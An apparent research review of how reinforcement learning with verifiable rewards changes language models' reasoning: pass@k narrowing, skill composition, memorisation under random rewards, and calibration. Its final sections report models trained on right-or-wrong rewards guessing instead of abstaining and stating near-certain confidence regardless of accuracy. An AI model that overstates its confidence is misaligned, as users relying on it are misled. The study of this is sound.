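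Yuan and colleagues propose nearly the opposite remedy, concentrating on the problems that Zhou protects. The two are compatible if training on easy problems harms performance on hard ones, since one can either train less on the easy problems or shield the hard ones. Zhou reports a pass@256 of 73.0 per cent with the shield, against 69.1 for the base model and 68.3 for GRPO alone. The base model's scores, and those of one GRPO run, are identical to the ones Yue and colleagues published, so they add no independent measurement of the crossing. Zhou's figures also need caution because the paper's counts of lost problems are inconsistent, with about 201 in total but 654 in a subset of the same test.

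A small calculation shows how shared strategies can make the curves cross. Suppose one strategy always solves 80 per cent of problems and fails on the rest, and another solves only the remaining 20 per cent. A base model that uses the first strategy 70 per cent of the time and the second otherwise has a pass@1 of 62 per cent and a pass@256 of almost 100 per cent. If training raises the use of the first strategy to 99.9 per cent, pass@1 rises to 80 per cent, but pass@256 falls to 85 per cent.

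Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, any update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. If the hardest problems can also be solved only by strategies that do worse than average overall, the pass@k curves of the base and trained models must cross. But if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can switch to it without any loss. And if each problem had its own separate policy, exact training would never lower the success rate on any problem.

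Liu concludes from this that reinforcement can move a model along the trade-off between pass@1 and pass@k but not beyond it. The conclusion depends on the assumption that each strategy's success rate on each problem is fixed, so training can change how often the language model uses a strategy but not how well it carries it out.

### Where in a solution the narrowing occurs

To separate choosing an approach from carrying it out, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used Countdown. In this puzzle, a player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target, and a program can list every valid solution. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for instance, one can start with "4 times" or "5 minus". They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives, and tested it on 150 new puzzles:

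| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of valid solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Training first widened the range of puzzles the model could solve and then narrowed it. Comparing the first and last rows would therefore suggest that reinforcement learning widens this range, while comparing steps 50 and 275 would suggest that it narrows it. Part of the early widening came from learning the format, since fewer than 3 per cent of the base model's outputs followed the required layout. At step 275, the model failed to solve 33 puzzles that it had solved at step 50, even with 2,048 attempts at each.

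The losses were concentrated at the start of the solution. Zhou and Li measured how much less likely valid solutions became between steps 25 and 275. The log-probability per token fell by an average of 4.50 nats before the first arithmetic operation and 0.28 nats after it. They then gave the trained model a short opening to complete, such as "Let me try: 4 *". The model completed a solution of the chosen kind in 1.8 per cent of attempts without the opening and 21.2 per cent with it.

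In 28 cases, the model used an opening at step 50 but not in any of 320 attempts at step 275. When given those openings, the later model finished the solution 53 per cent of the time, and the earlier model 48 per cent. So the model had stopped trying these approaches but could still carry them out. Across all openings, its success rate when given one rose by about 11 percentage points between the two steps. The fixed strategies in Liu's theorem rule out this kind of improvement.

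Because the ability survives, developers can recover some of the variety without retraining. Zhou and Li blended the weights of the final model's later layers with the weights those layers had at step 50. This raised the share of valid solutions found from 11.1 to 15.2 per cent without reducing single-attempt accuracy. Asking the model for a different method recovered much less of the variety.

In Countdown, a model writes only about six to ten tokens after the opening, so choosing the opening is most of the task. In ordinary mathematics problems, a model can also make mistakes after the opening. Still, when Zhou and Li started trained models from first calculations that only the base model had used, the trained models reached the right answer 85 per cent of the time on GSM8K and 71 per cent on MATH500.

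Narrowing doesn't happen in every training programme. OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then on preferences, then with RLVR. The RLVR stage raised average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks from 50.8 to 61.3 per cent and pass@64 from 78.4 to 82.8 per cent. The variety of the model's opening calculations fell only a little. The earlier stages may have given the model more than one reliable way to solve each problem, although comparing finished models can't isolate the cause.

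### Reinforcement with a little teaching

When every rollout in a group fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, so another option is to supply a few successes from outside. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in three rounds with five models in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each round, they sampled 256 answers per training problem to find problems the model rarely or never solved. They picked ten of each kind, trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to them, and then applied GRPO to a wider set of problems chosen by difficulty.

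Averaged over three benchmarks and the five models, the new training raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the starting models left 538 problems unsolved. The newly trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the starting models could solve, which left 350 unsolved.

The gain can't all be attributed to reinforcement, because the teacher's solutions also helped. Some of the starting scores also look too low. One model that had already learned long reasoning from R1 scored 0 per cent at pass@1 on AIME 2024 and 15 per cent on MATH500. A length limit or an unfamiliar answer format may have caused many of its failures, in which case part of the later gain came only from presenting answers better. The study is better evidence that a little outside help can make failed problems trainable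 than that reinforcement discovers new solutions by itself.

### What "unsolved" means

Failure in 256 attempts doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds 1.2 per cent of the time will fail all 256 attempts about one time in 20. More importantly, a slight improvement at each step can greatly raise the success rate on a long problem.

The table extends the earlier example of a 20-step task, in which the base model got each step right 10 per cent of the time and the trained model 95 per cent. It assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently:

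| Success on each step | Success on the whole task | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10²⁰ | practically 0 |
| 60% | 1 in 27,000 | 1% |
| 70% | 1 in 1,250 | 18% |
| 80% | 1 in 87 | 95% |
| 95% | 36% | practically 100% |

If the success rate on each step rises from 60 to 80 per cent, the task goes from almost never being solved in 256 attempts to almost always being solved, even though the trained model takes the same kinds of step as before. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent would make the model seem to have lost an ability altogether.

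The model in the first row could not learn the full task by reinforcement on that task alone, because no run would ever sample a success. But it would succeed at a two-step task that needs the same skills once in 100 attempts, so about 15 per cent of groups of 16 rollouts would contain a right answer. It could learn the steps on short tasks and use them on long ones. Pass@k on the long task would then show a new ability, even though the model could sometimes do each step before reinforcement.

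The number of attempts is also an imperfect measure of how much computation a model uses. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter base model averaged 3,248 tokens per answer and its trained version averaged 6,504, so the base model could have made about twice as many attempts with the same number of tokens. Base models also often answer in the wrong format or continue past the answer, so a better prompt might raise their scores without training.

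### Three meanings of "new"

When researchers disagree about whether reinforcement gives a model new abilities, they often mean different things by "new".

A solution could count as new if the base model gives it a probability of exactly zero. The support theorems discussed earlier use this definition, but almost nothing that anyone would want a language model to write meets it.

A solution can also count as new if the base model was so unlikely to produce it that no practical number of attempts would have found it. Pass@k measures this, but only up to the chosen k. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would include a correct solution given astronomically many attempts, and their argument relies on base models succeeding within 128 or 1,024 attempts. By this standard, the results in *ProRL* and on the 20-step task both count as gains, and a drop in a solution's probability from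 one in 100 to one in a million counts as a loss.

Finally, the trained model might use a method the base model doesn't have, such as a different type of argument. Pass@k is weak evidence about this, because a model can reach a new answer with familiar steps or find a new method for a problem it could already solve.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much of a trained model's advantage depends on a few token choices. On 120 AIME problems, GRPO had raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They let the base model write the solutions but used the trained model's preferred next token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at about 4 per cent of positions. This raised pass@1 to 18.4 per cent, about nine-tenths of the gain. Using the base model's preferred token at the same positions, after the same opening word, gave only 14.7 per cent. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5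 per cent of the problems and the trained model alone solved 61.4 per cent, so the combination kept more of the variety than the trained model did.

Part of the gain was unrelated to mathematical method. The trained model nearly always began its answers with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word raised its pass@1 to 13.2 per cent, which achieved about a third of the full improvement. The word probably leads the base model to continue in the style of a careful worked solution.

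This result agrees with the hybrid models of Venhoff and colleagues, in which a few well-timed changes let a base model reason much better. It doesn't prove that the trained model had no new methods, because one token can commit a solution to an approach, and the trained model chose those tokens based on the whole solution so far. Zhang and colleagues also found that sharpening the base model's distribution, which makes likely solutions more likely, gave no consistent gain on AIME. The trained model had learned something about which decisions lead to right answers that the base model's probabilities alone didn't provide.

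To show that a method is new, researchers would need to know what the base model saw in pretraining and be able to recognise the method when it appears. This is difficult with web text but possible when they write the training data themselves.

### Proofs of open problems

In late 2026, AI systems settled several mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recounts how an Anthropic model found an operator that doesn't. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof, published by OpenAI, that the number of arithmetic operations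 needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices grows as n to the power 9/4.

Nobody had written these proofs before, so they show that language models can do more than repeat what people have already worked out. They don't settle the dispute about reinforcement, because that concerns what a base model could write with enough attempts, and a base model can also write things that nobody has written. A proof might combine known techniques in a way that was astronomically unlikely before reinforcement, or it might depend mostly on a better base model, with reinforcement training the model to keep working until it finishes.

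The proofs come from finished systems, which combine pretraining, several kinds of fine-tuning, and often tools and extensive search. To tell which stage made the proofs possible, a laboratory would have to give the base model the same problem with the same tools and a comparable budget, then repeat the test after each stage of training. Even if the base model failed, that would show only that it couldn't find the proof within that budget.

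Pass@k at large k also matters in practice for research of this kind. When a computer can check a proof, one success in a million attempts is enough. A reinforcement learning run that made a model more reliable on routine problems but removed rare approaches could make it less likely to find the proof at all.

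## Experiments in which the pretraining data are known

Outside researchers rarely know what data a public model was pretrained on. Many of the studies above use Qwen models, whose developers have not published the synthetic mathematics and code in their training data. A method that the base model doesn't use in 1,024 attempts may still have appeared in those data thousands of times, and a problem it solves easily may be one it has memorised. Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on text they choose, or invent tasks that can't have been on the web.

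### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. According to a review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), this raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse.

A random reward doesn't favour any answer on average, so the improvement must have come largely from something the model already had, possibly memory of the test problems. When given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the remaining text for 54.6 per cent of the problems, against 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, and only correct rewards helped reliably on a benchmark that didn't overlap with the pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and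 found that even rewarding wrong answers raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 score. It also found that the official chat format sharply lowered Qwen base models' scores, so part of any later gain may be recovery from that drop.

Memory may not be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues thought that GRPO's clipping rule favoured the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy. It also reports that the problems it used for training are not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards push the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

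*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one trained on a further 5 billion tokens, or about 0.13 per cent more text. Both learned from the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, but the results differed, so the difference must come from what the checkpoints had already learned.

Memorised answers can make a useless reward look effective. They also raise the base model's pass@k, which can make a useful reward appear to add nothing.

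### One format takes over

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text mixed with up to three sets of worked problems. Each set has a recognisable format. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written in two different styles of code, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary prose. They then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, and tracked which format the models used.

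The smaller model, pretrained on all three sets, switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format during the first pass through the problems. Accuracy rose most during the same period, but pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end. With a KL coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the model kept some prose answers and pass@64 remained stable, while pass@1 was about the same.

The format a model settled on wasn't always the most common or the most accurate. One model, pretrained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, at first wrote 62 per cent of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28 per cent in the TinyGSM style, but ended up using the TinyGSM style. Another model, pretrained with eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1, started with similar shares. Its answers in the TinyGSM style were more accurate at first, but it settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 style and its overall accuracy dropped.

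If each format's accuracy stayed fixed, exact gradient ascent would favour the more accurate of two formats, because that format would always earn more than the average reward. Sampling luck or changes in accuracy during training must therefore have led the model to the less accurate one. This resembles the case of the monopolist who settles on the wrong price, except that the model had produced the better format many times before it stopped using it.

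Amplifying a format doesn't explain all of the improvement. The billion-parameter models did reinforcement learning on GSM8K alone, but they also got better at the harder MATH-500. The model pretrained on all three sets rose from 33.4 to 43.8 per cent, and one whose only worked problems came from TinyGSM rose from 4.8 to 9.6 per cent. The larger gain may have come partly from OpenMathInstruct, which includes solutions to problems from the same source as MATH-500.

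### Problems just beyond the pretraining range

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, also controlled how hard the pretraining problems were, by varying the number of arithmetic operations. They trained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems, such as working out how many animals live in a zoo from facts about elephants and lions. A program checked every step, and an answer counted as correct only if all the required steps were also correct.

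Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts, the base model solved nearly all problems of that length, some with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then ran GRPO on problems from one of four ranges of operation counts. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, whichever range they used. Training on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 percentage points, and the improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations. When training used only 7 to 10 operations or only 17 to 20, the reward barely rose, because the model already solved most of the easier problems and almost none of the harder ones.

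Zhang and colleagues think this explains why Yue and colleagues' results on standard mathematics problems, which resemble those in the familiar range, differ from *ProRL*'s results on less familiar tasks.

A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data came from a particular story setting. Pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations in one setting but only two-operation problems in the other. Reinforcement learning then used problems of all lengths, drawn equally from both settings. When the second setting made up 0.1 per cent or less of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to solve longer problems in that setting. At 1 per cent, it could solve even 20-operation problems. That share is small, but 1 per cent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million, far more text than exists on many specialised subjects.

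Zhang and colleagues also split a fixed compute budget between reinforcement and mid-training, which is further next-token prediction on narrower data. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. Using 20 per cent of the budget for reinforcement gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems of that length, while 80 per cent worked better on longer ones. On the longer problems, combining the two stages beat reinforcement alone by 10.8 percentage points.

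### Combining known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model that knows two skills separately can learn to combine them. They wrote 25 string-transforming functions with meaningless names, such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned the functions one at a time. It wrote worked answers with each function's code in the prompt, and was then trained on the correct answers with the code removed, so it had to remember what each function did.

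In the second stage, the model had to apply one function to the result of another. If one function removes repeated adjacent letters and another reverses the string, "balloon" becomes "balon" and then "nolab". The researchers tested the model on functions they had left out of this stage. Supervised fine-tuning here means training on the model's own correct answers.

| Second-stage training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
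|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning that included pairs also raised accuracy on four nested functions from about 1 to 15 per cent. On five, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts, whereas the lead shrinks when such curves cross. The skill did weaken with depth. If the trained model had applied every function as reliably as it did in pairs, where it scored 64 per cent, it would have scored 51 per cent on three functions and 41 per cent on four. Longer intermediate strings may account for some of the shortfall.

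Learning to combine skills on string functions also helped with Countdown. A model that had learned Countdown's basic skills solved 17 per cent of three-number puzzles, and reinforcement learning on nested string functions raised this to 35 per cent without any on Countdown itself. A model without those basic skills failed completely.

Llama's pretraining data are still unknown but surely include code with nested functions, so the model may have learned to work through nested calls during pretraining. Before the second stage, more than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting, but it had just trained on many single-function problems, which could have taught it to expect only one function. In that case, reinforcement might have restored an ability the model already had.

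Later studies disagree about how much a model must know before reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five algebra problems. The training helped only if the model had first trained on some worked two-part examples, even though it could solve the parts separately. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model could already solve in some attempts. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on writing programs. They found that supervised examples taught the models to combine operations if the examples had no shortcut. Reinforcement learning maintained this ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

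Studies agree more closely that practising skills separately is not enough. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills often did well on each but seldom on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills more than training on the separate skills improves the combined tasks. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems reached 69 per cent accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78 and 58 per cent. The result shows that such training works at larger sizes, but these were public models that may already have learned to chain problems in pretraining.

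A model that learns to combine skills may do so unevenly. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained on Countdown could build arithmetic expressions of shapes they had not trained on. They mastered shallow, balanced expressions first, and some lopsided ones remained difficult.

### A new method that researchers can identify

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a task in which a program can classify every step a model takes. They pretrained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial grammar with 20 symbols. A rule such as b → dff lets the model expand b into dff or contract dff back into b. The pretraining text consisted of random chains of these steps. During reinforcement learning, the model received a string and had to reduce it to the single symbol that had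 generated it.

A limit of 256 tokens was too short for solving the harder problems one rule at a time, so the model could finish them only by taking shortcuts, such as contracting bae straight to a, which combines ae → c with bc → a. The pretraining text contained no such shortcuts. Given 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems, the base model solved 14 problems and none of the 32 hardest. After GRPO, the model could solve problems from the hardest groups within 16 attempts. Shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered ordinary contractions by about iteration 12,500, so the change would not have appeared in a short run.

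Supervised training on the model's own successful outputs improved performance faster at first but then levelled off. It also produced many invalid shortcuts, because the reward checked the final symbol and the layout but not whether each step was allowed. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and the same invalid step appears in two of the successes and three of the failures. Supervised training teaches the model to copy the step from the two successes. GRPO gives each success an advantage of 1 and each failure −1, so on balance it makes the step less likely. This fits *RL in Name Only?*, in which supervised training on both right and wrong answers matched GRPO.

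Abdulsalam and colleagues also changed the pretraining text, and found that shortcuts emerged more readily when contractions often followed one another. A model trained on a control text, with about the same proportion of contractions but fewer in a row, lacked practice at carrying out several in sequence and did much worse at developing shortcuts.

They repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, after teaching it to remove one gate at a time. At four increasing levels of difficulty, the model trained with GRPO solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. On seven of nine circuits, the GRPO model also correctly used a simplification that it had neither seen nor needed in training.

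With a higher token limit, the starting models might have solved many of the same problems one step at a time. The experiments therefore support the claim that reinforcement learning can produce a new method more strongly than the claim that it lets models solve problems they otherwise could not.

### When no attempt succeeds

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which a model had no measurable chance of success. Their set of programming tasks, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining.

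In one family of puzzles, the model must build a factory that accepts any tape containing a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, which puts its average success rate below about one in 4,000. GRPO with a reward only for passing every test made no progress because, as explained earlier, there was no signal to learn from. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of tests it passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost no complete solutions.

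When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward from that point, the model's success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps. It then rose sharply, and the model eventually solved every test puzzle.

Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking" and attribute it to the discovery of a key strategy, but the curve could have the same shape without a sudden discovery. When successes are rare, the number that training finds is proportional to the success rate, and so is the amount by which each one raises that rate. Progress is therefore roughly proportional to the square of the success rate, so going from 0.1 to 1 per cent takes about ten times as long as going from 1 to 10 per cent. A model that improved throughout would still seem stuck for a long time. Stopping the run after 400 steps would have led to the wrong conclusion that reinforcement learning couldn't teach the task.

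With partial credit, the model passed more individual tests on a harder Manufactoria family but never produced a complete solution. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were the right kind. Puzzles about recognising patterns in tape led to near-complete mastery of the original family, while equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not.

Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It separately learned skills such as handling gravity or a moving box, then solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined them, up from almost none. *OMEGA* had found little transfer, and they suggest that the model did better here because code lets it join separate modules. It still solved almost none of the problems that required a different idea, such as recognising a starting position that makes the motion repeat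 perfectly.

### Conditions for a gain, and the limits of small models

When reinforcement learning added an ability in these experiments, the model already had most of the component skills. Llama had learned the individual string functions, and the grammar model had been trained on runs of contractions. Yuan and colleagues note that their results show such skills to be sufficient, not strictly necessary. Learning a basic skill from scratch by trial and error would probably take far more attempts.

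The training problems also had to be difficult but within the model's reach. With a pass-or-fail reward, the model needs some way to reach a first success. For problems far beyond its current ability, developers can provide one by giving partial credit, as in DELTA, or by supplying a few solutions, as Cai and colleagues did.

Nobody knows how often the training of frontier models meets these conditions. Their pretraining covers far more skills than Zhang and colleagues' word problems, so it is more likely to include the component skills. But it is also more likely to include combinations of them, which leaves less for reinforcement learning to add. The 1 per cent threshold and the 450-step wait depend on particular models and tasks, so there is no reason to expect the same numbers elsewhere.

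A modest change in model size can reverse a result. Zhao and colleagues' 150-million-parameter model came to answer in code, but their billion-parameter model, trained on the same mixture, came to answer mostly in prose. Prose was the larger model's least common format at the start and was less accurate than TinyGSM's format. Similarly, a 4-billion-parameter model's failure on problems that need a new idea is weak evidence about the systems that settled open mathematical questions in late 2026.

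Synthetic tasks also have a complete list of basic steps, which real mathematics lacks. A laboratory could search its own pretraining data for a method that a model began to use only after reinforcement learning, but to show that the method was new, it would have to recognise the same idea in different notation or in a proof about something else.

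## What happens to a model's confidence

Most of the experiments so far measure how many answers a model gets right. A model can get more answers right while its confidence becomes a worse guide to which ones are right. As the "tea" example showed, a model's probabilities start as estimates of which text comes next, and training by reward turns them into a rule for choosing the next token.

If a model gives a token a probability of 0.9, sampling will produce that token nine times in ten, so the probability is always accurate as a forecast of the model's own output. It can still be badly wrong as a forecast of what a person would write, or of whether the answer is true.

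### Token probabilities, stated confidence and abstention

Token probability, stated confidence and willingness to abstain are separate behaviours, and training can change one without changing the others. Suppose a user asks for the year of a minor battle. The model reasons for a page, settles on 1642 and writes those digits with a probability of 0.99, because its reasoning has just named that year. When the user asks how sure it is, it writes "60 per cent". Instead of giving a year, it could have said that it didn't know.

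A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 36 are right, and 40 answers with confidence 0.5, of which 20 are right. The gap is 0.3 in the first bin and 0 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.18.

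A model that always states 60 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates the two.

### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an argument for why pretraining produces calibrated token probabilities. A model might give a set of texts a total probability of 0.9, although they make up only 0.7 of the data. We could multiply the probabilities of those texts by a factor s, then rescale all probabilities to add up to 1. At s = 1, the loss rises with s at a rate of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so a slightly smaller s would lower the loss. If the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment, no such gap can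 remain once training has reached a minimum.

Kalai and colleagues reprint the best-known evidence, a pair of plots from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the probability the pretrained model gave to A, B, C or D closely matched how often that letter was right. After reinforcement learning, the match was much worse.

Later work found the same contrast in whole answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) treats answers with the same meaning as one answer. Base models were well calibrated by this measure, including some with a billion parameters or fewer. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and an instruction-tuned version were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the model directly to human comparisons. Standard DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, so training on the model's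 own fresh samples can't explain the loss of calibration. The study attributes it to DPO's objective, which, unlike log loss, doesn't reward accurate probabilities.

Reasoning before answering could also make a model poorly calibrated. The study's theory is that a base model is calibrated when it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely each answer is. A long calculation settles the answer only near the end, so a model that reasons first may not be able to make that prediction. Comparing a base model that answers at once with a trained model that reasons first therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of reasoning.

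A well-calibrated base model still makes false statements. If it is unsure of someone's birthday, it samples one of the possible dates. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise writes "I don't know" never makes these mistakes, although it predicts text very badly. Moving a model away from pure prediction can therefore make it more truthful, if the reward favours truthfulness.

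### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. A model with a 5 per cent chance of being right earns 0.05 on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer instead costs c points, guessing with a chance p of being right earns p − c(1 − p), which is positive only when

p > c/(1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75 per cent, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90 per cent.

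GRPO turns this incentive into changes in the weights. Suppose a model produces 16 rollouts on a hard question, abstaining in six and guessing in ten, and one guess is right. With no penalty for wrong answers, the right guess gets an advantage of 3.87 and every other rollout gets −0.26, so the advantages sum to 1.55 for the guesses and −1.55 for the abstentions. If none of the guesses is right, every reward is 0 and the group has no effect, so it doesn't offset the push towards guessing from groups with a lucky guess.

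With a penalty of 1 for errors, the average reward in the first group would be −0.5. The six abstentions would score above average, so training would make them more likely. But if all 16 rollouts are wrong guesses, training has no abstention to reinforce.

Kalai and colleagues trace the problem to the tests developers use to judge their models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. A model that abstained when unsure would score lower on these than an otherwise identical model that always guessed. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question's instructions, so that a model can adjust how confident it must be before answering. Their survey shows that the incentive to guess is common, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Some scoring has since changed. The testing firm Artificial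 Analysis (2026) bases 5 per cent of its main index on avoiding wrong guesses on a test of factual knowledge, and 10 per cent on accuracy on the same test.

### Stated confidence after right-or-wrong rewards

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then asked for a confidence with each answer on HotpotQA and six other datasets. The last row of the table shows results for RLCR, their own method, which also rewards accurate confidence.

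| | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After RLVR, the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers, at 37 per cent on HotpotQA and 46 per cent elsewhere. This would happen if the model claimed to be certain of nearly everything, which would also fit its AUROC of 0.50. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only because it got more answers right. The base model was not much better. If it was overconfident throughout, its errors imply an average stated confidence of about 93 per cent. A base model can thus have well-calibrated token probabilities and still be poor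 at stating its confidence in words, which it gets little practice at during pretraining.

The RLVR model retained some information about its own accuracy. The probability it gave to the tokens of its final answer tended to be higher when the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.72, higher than that of any of the stated confidences. The calibration error was still 0.36, and nearly all the probabilities were too high, because the model had usually reached an answer in its reasoning before writing it out.

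In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measure overconfidence using only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy, to avoid giving credit for higher accuracy. They trained an already fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and tested it on AIME 2024. Its average confidence rose from 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

Ma and colleagues argue that this follows from the objective, because the optimum puts all the probability on one correct solution. But any mixture of correct solutions earns the same reward, so the optimum doesn't have to favor one. A model that is certain of a right answer also isn't overconfident. The problem arises on new questions, where the model may be just as certain but wrong. The entropy collapse described earlier makes this more likely, but a model can vary its wording and still be overconfident about its answers.

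### Rewarding honest confidence

RLCR asks the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

a − (q − a)²

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports confidence q, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = p, so the model earns the highest average reward by reporting its actual chance of being right. At p = 0.3, a model that claims certainty averages −0.40, while one that reports 0.3 averages 0.09.

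If the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This would not hold if log loss replaced the squared error. At p = 0.3, an honest report would earn 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, and the model could do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong with zero confidence, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues point out that the term that scores confidence has to be bounded to rule this out.

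RLCR trains the model to report its confidence as a number, not to abstain. The user can then decide how much certainty the task requires. A drug dose requires more than a dinner suggestion because a mistake could do more harm.

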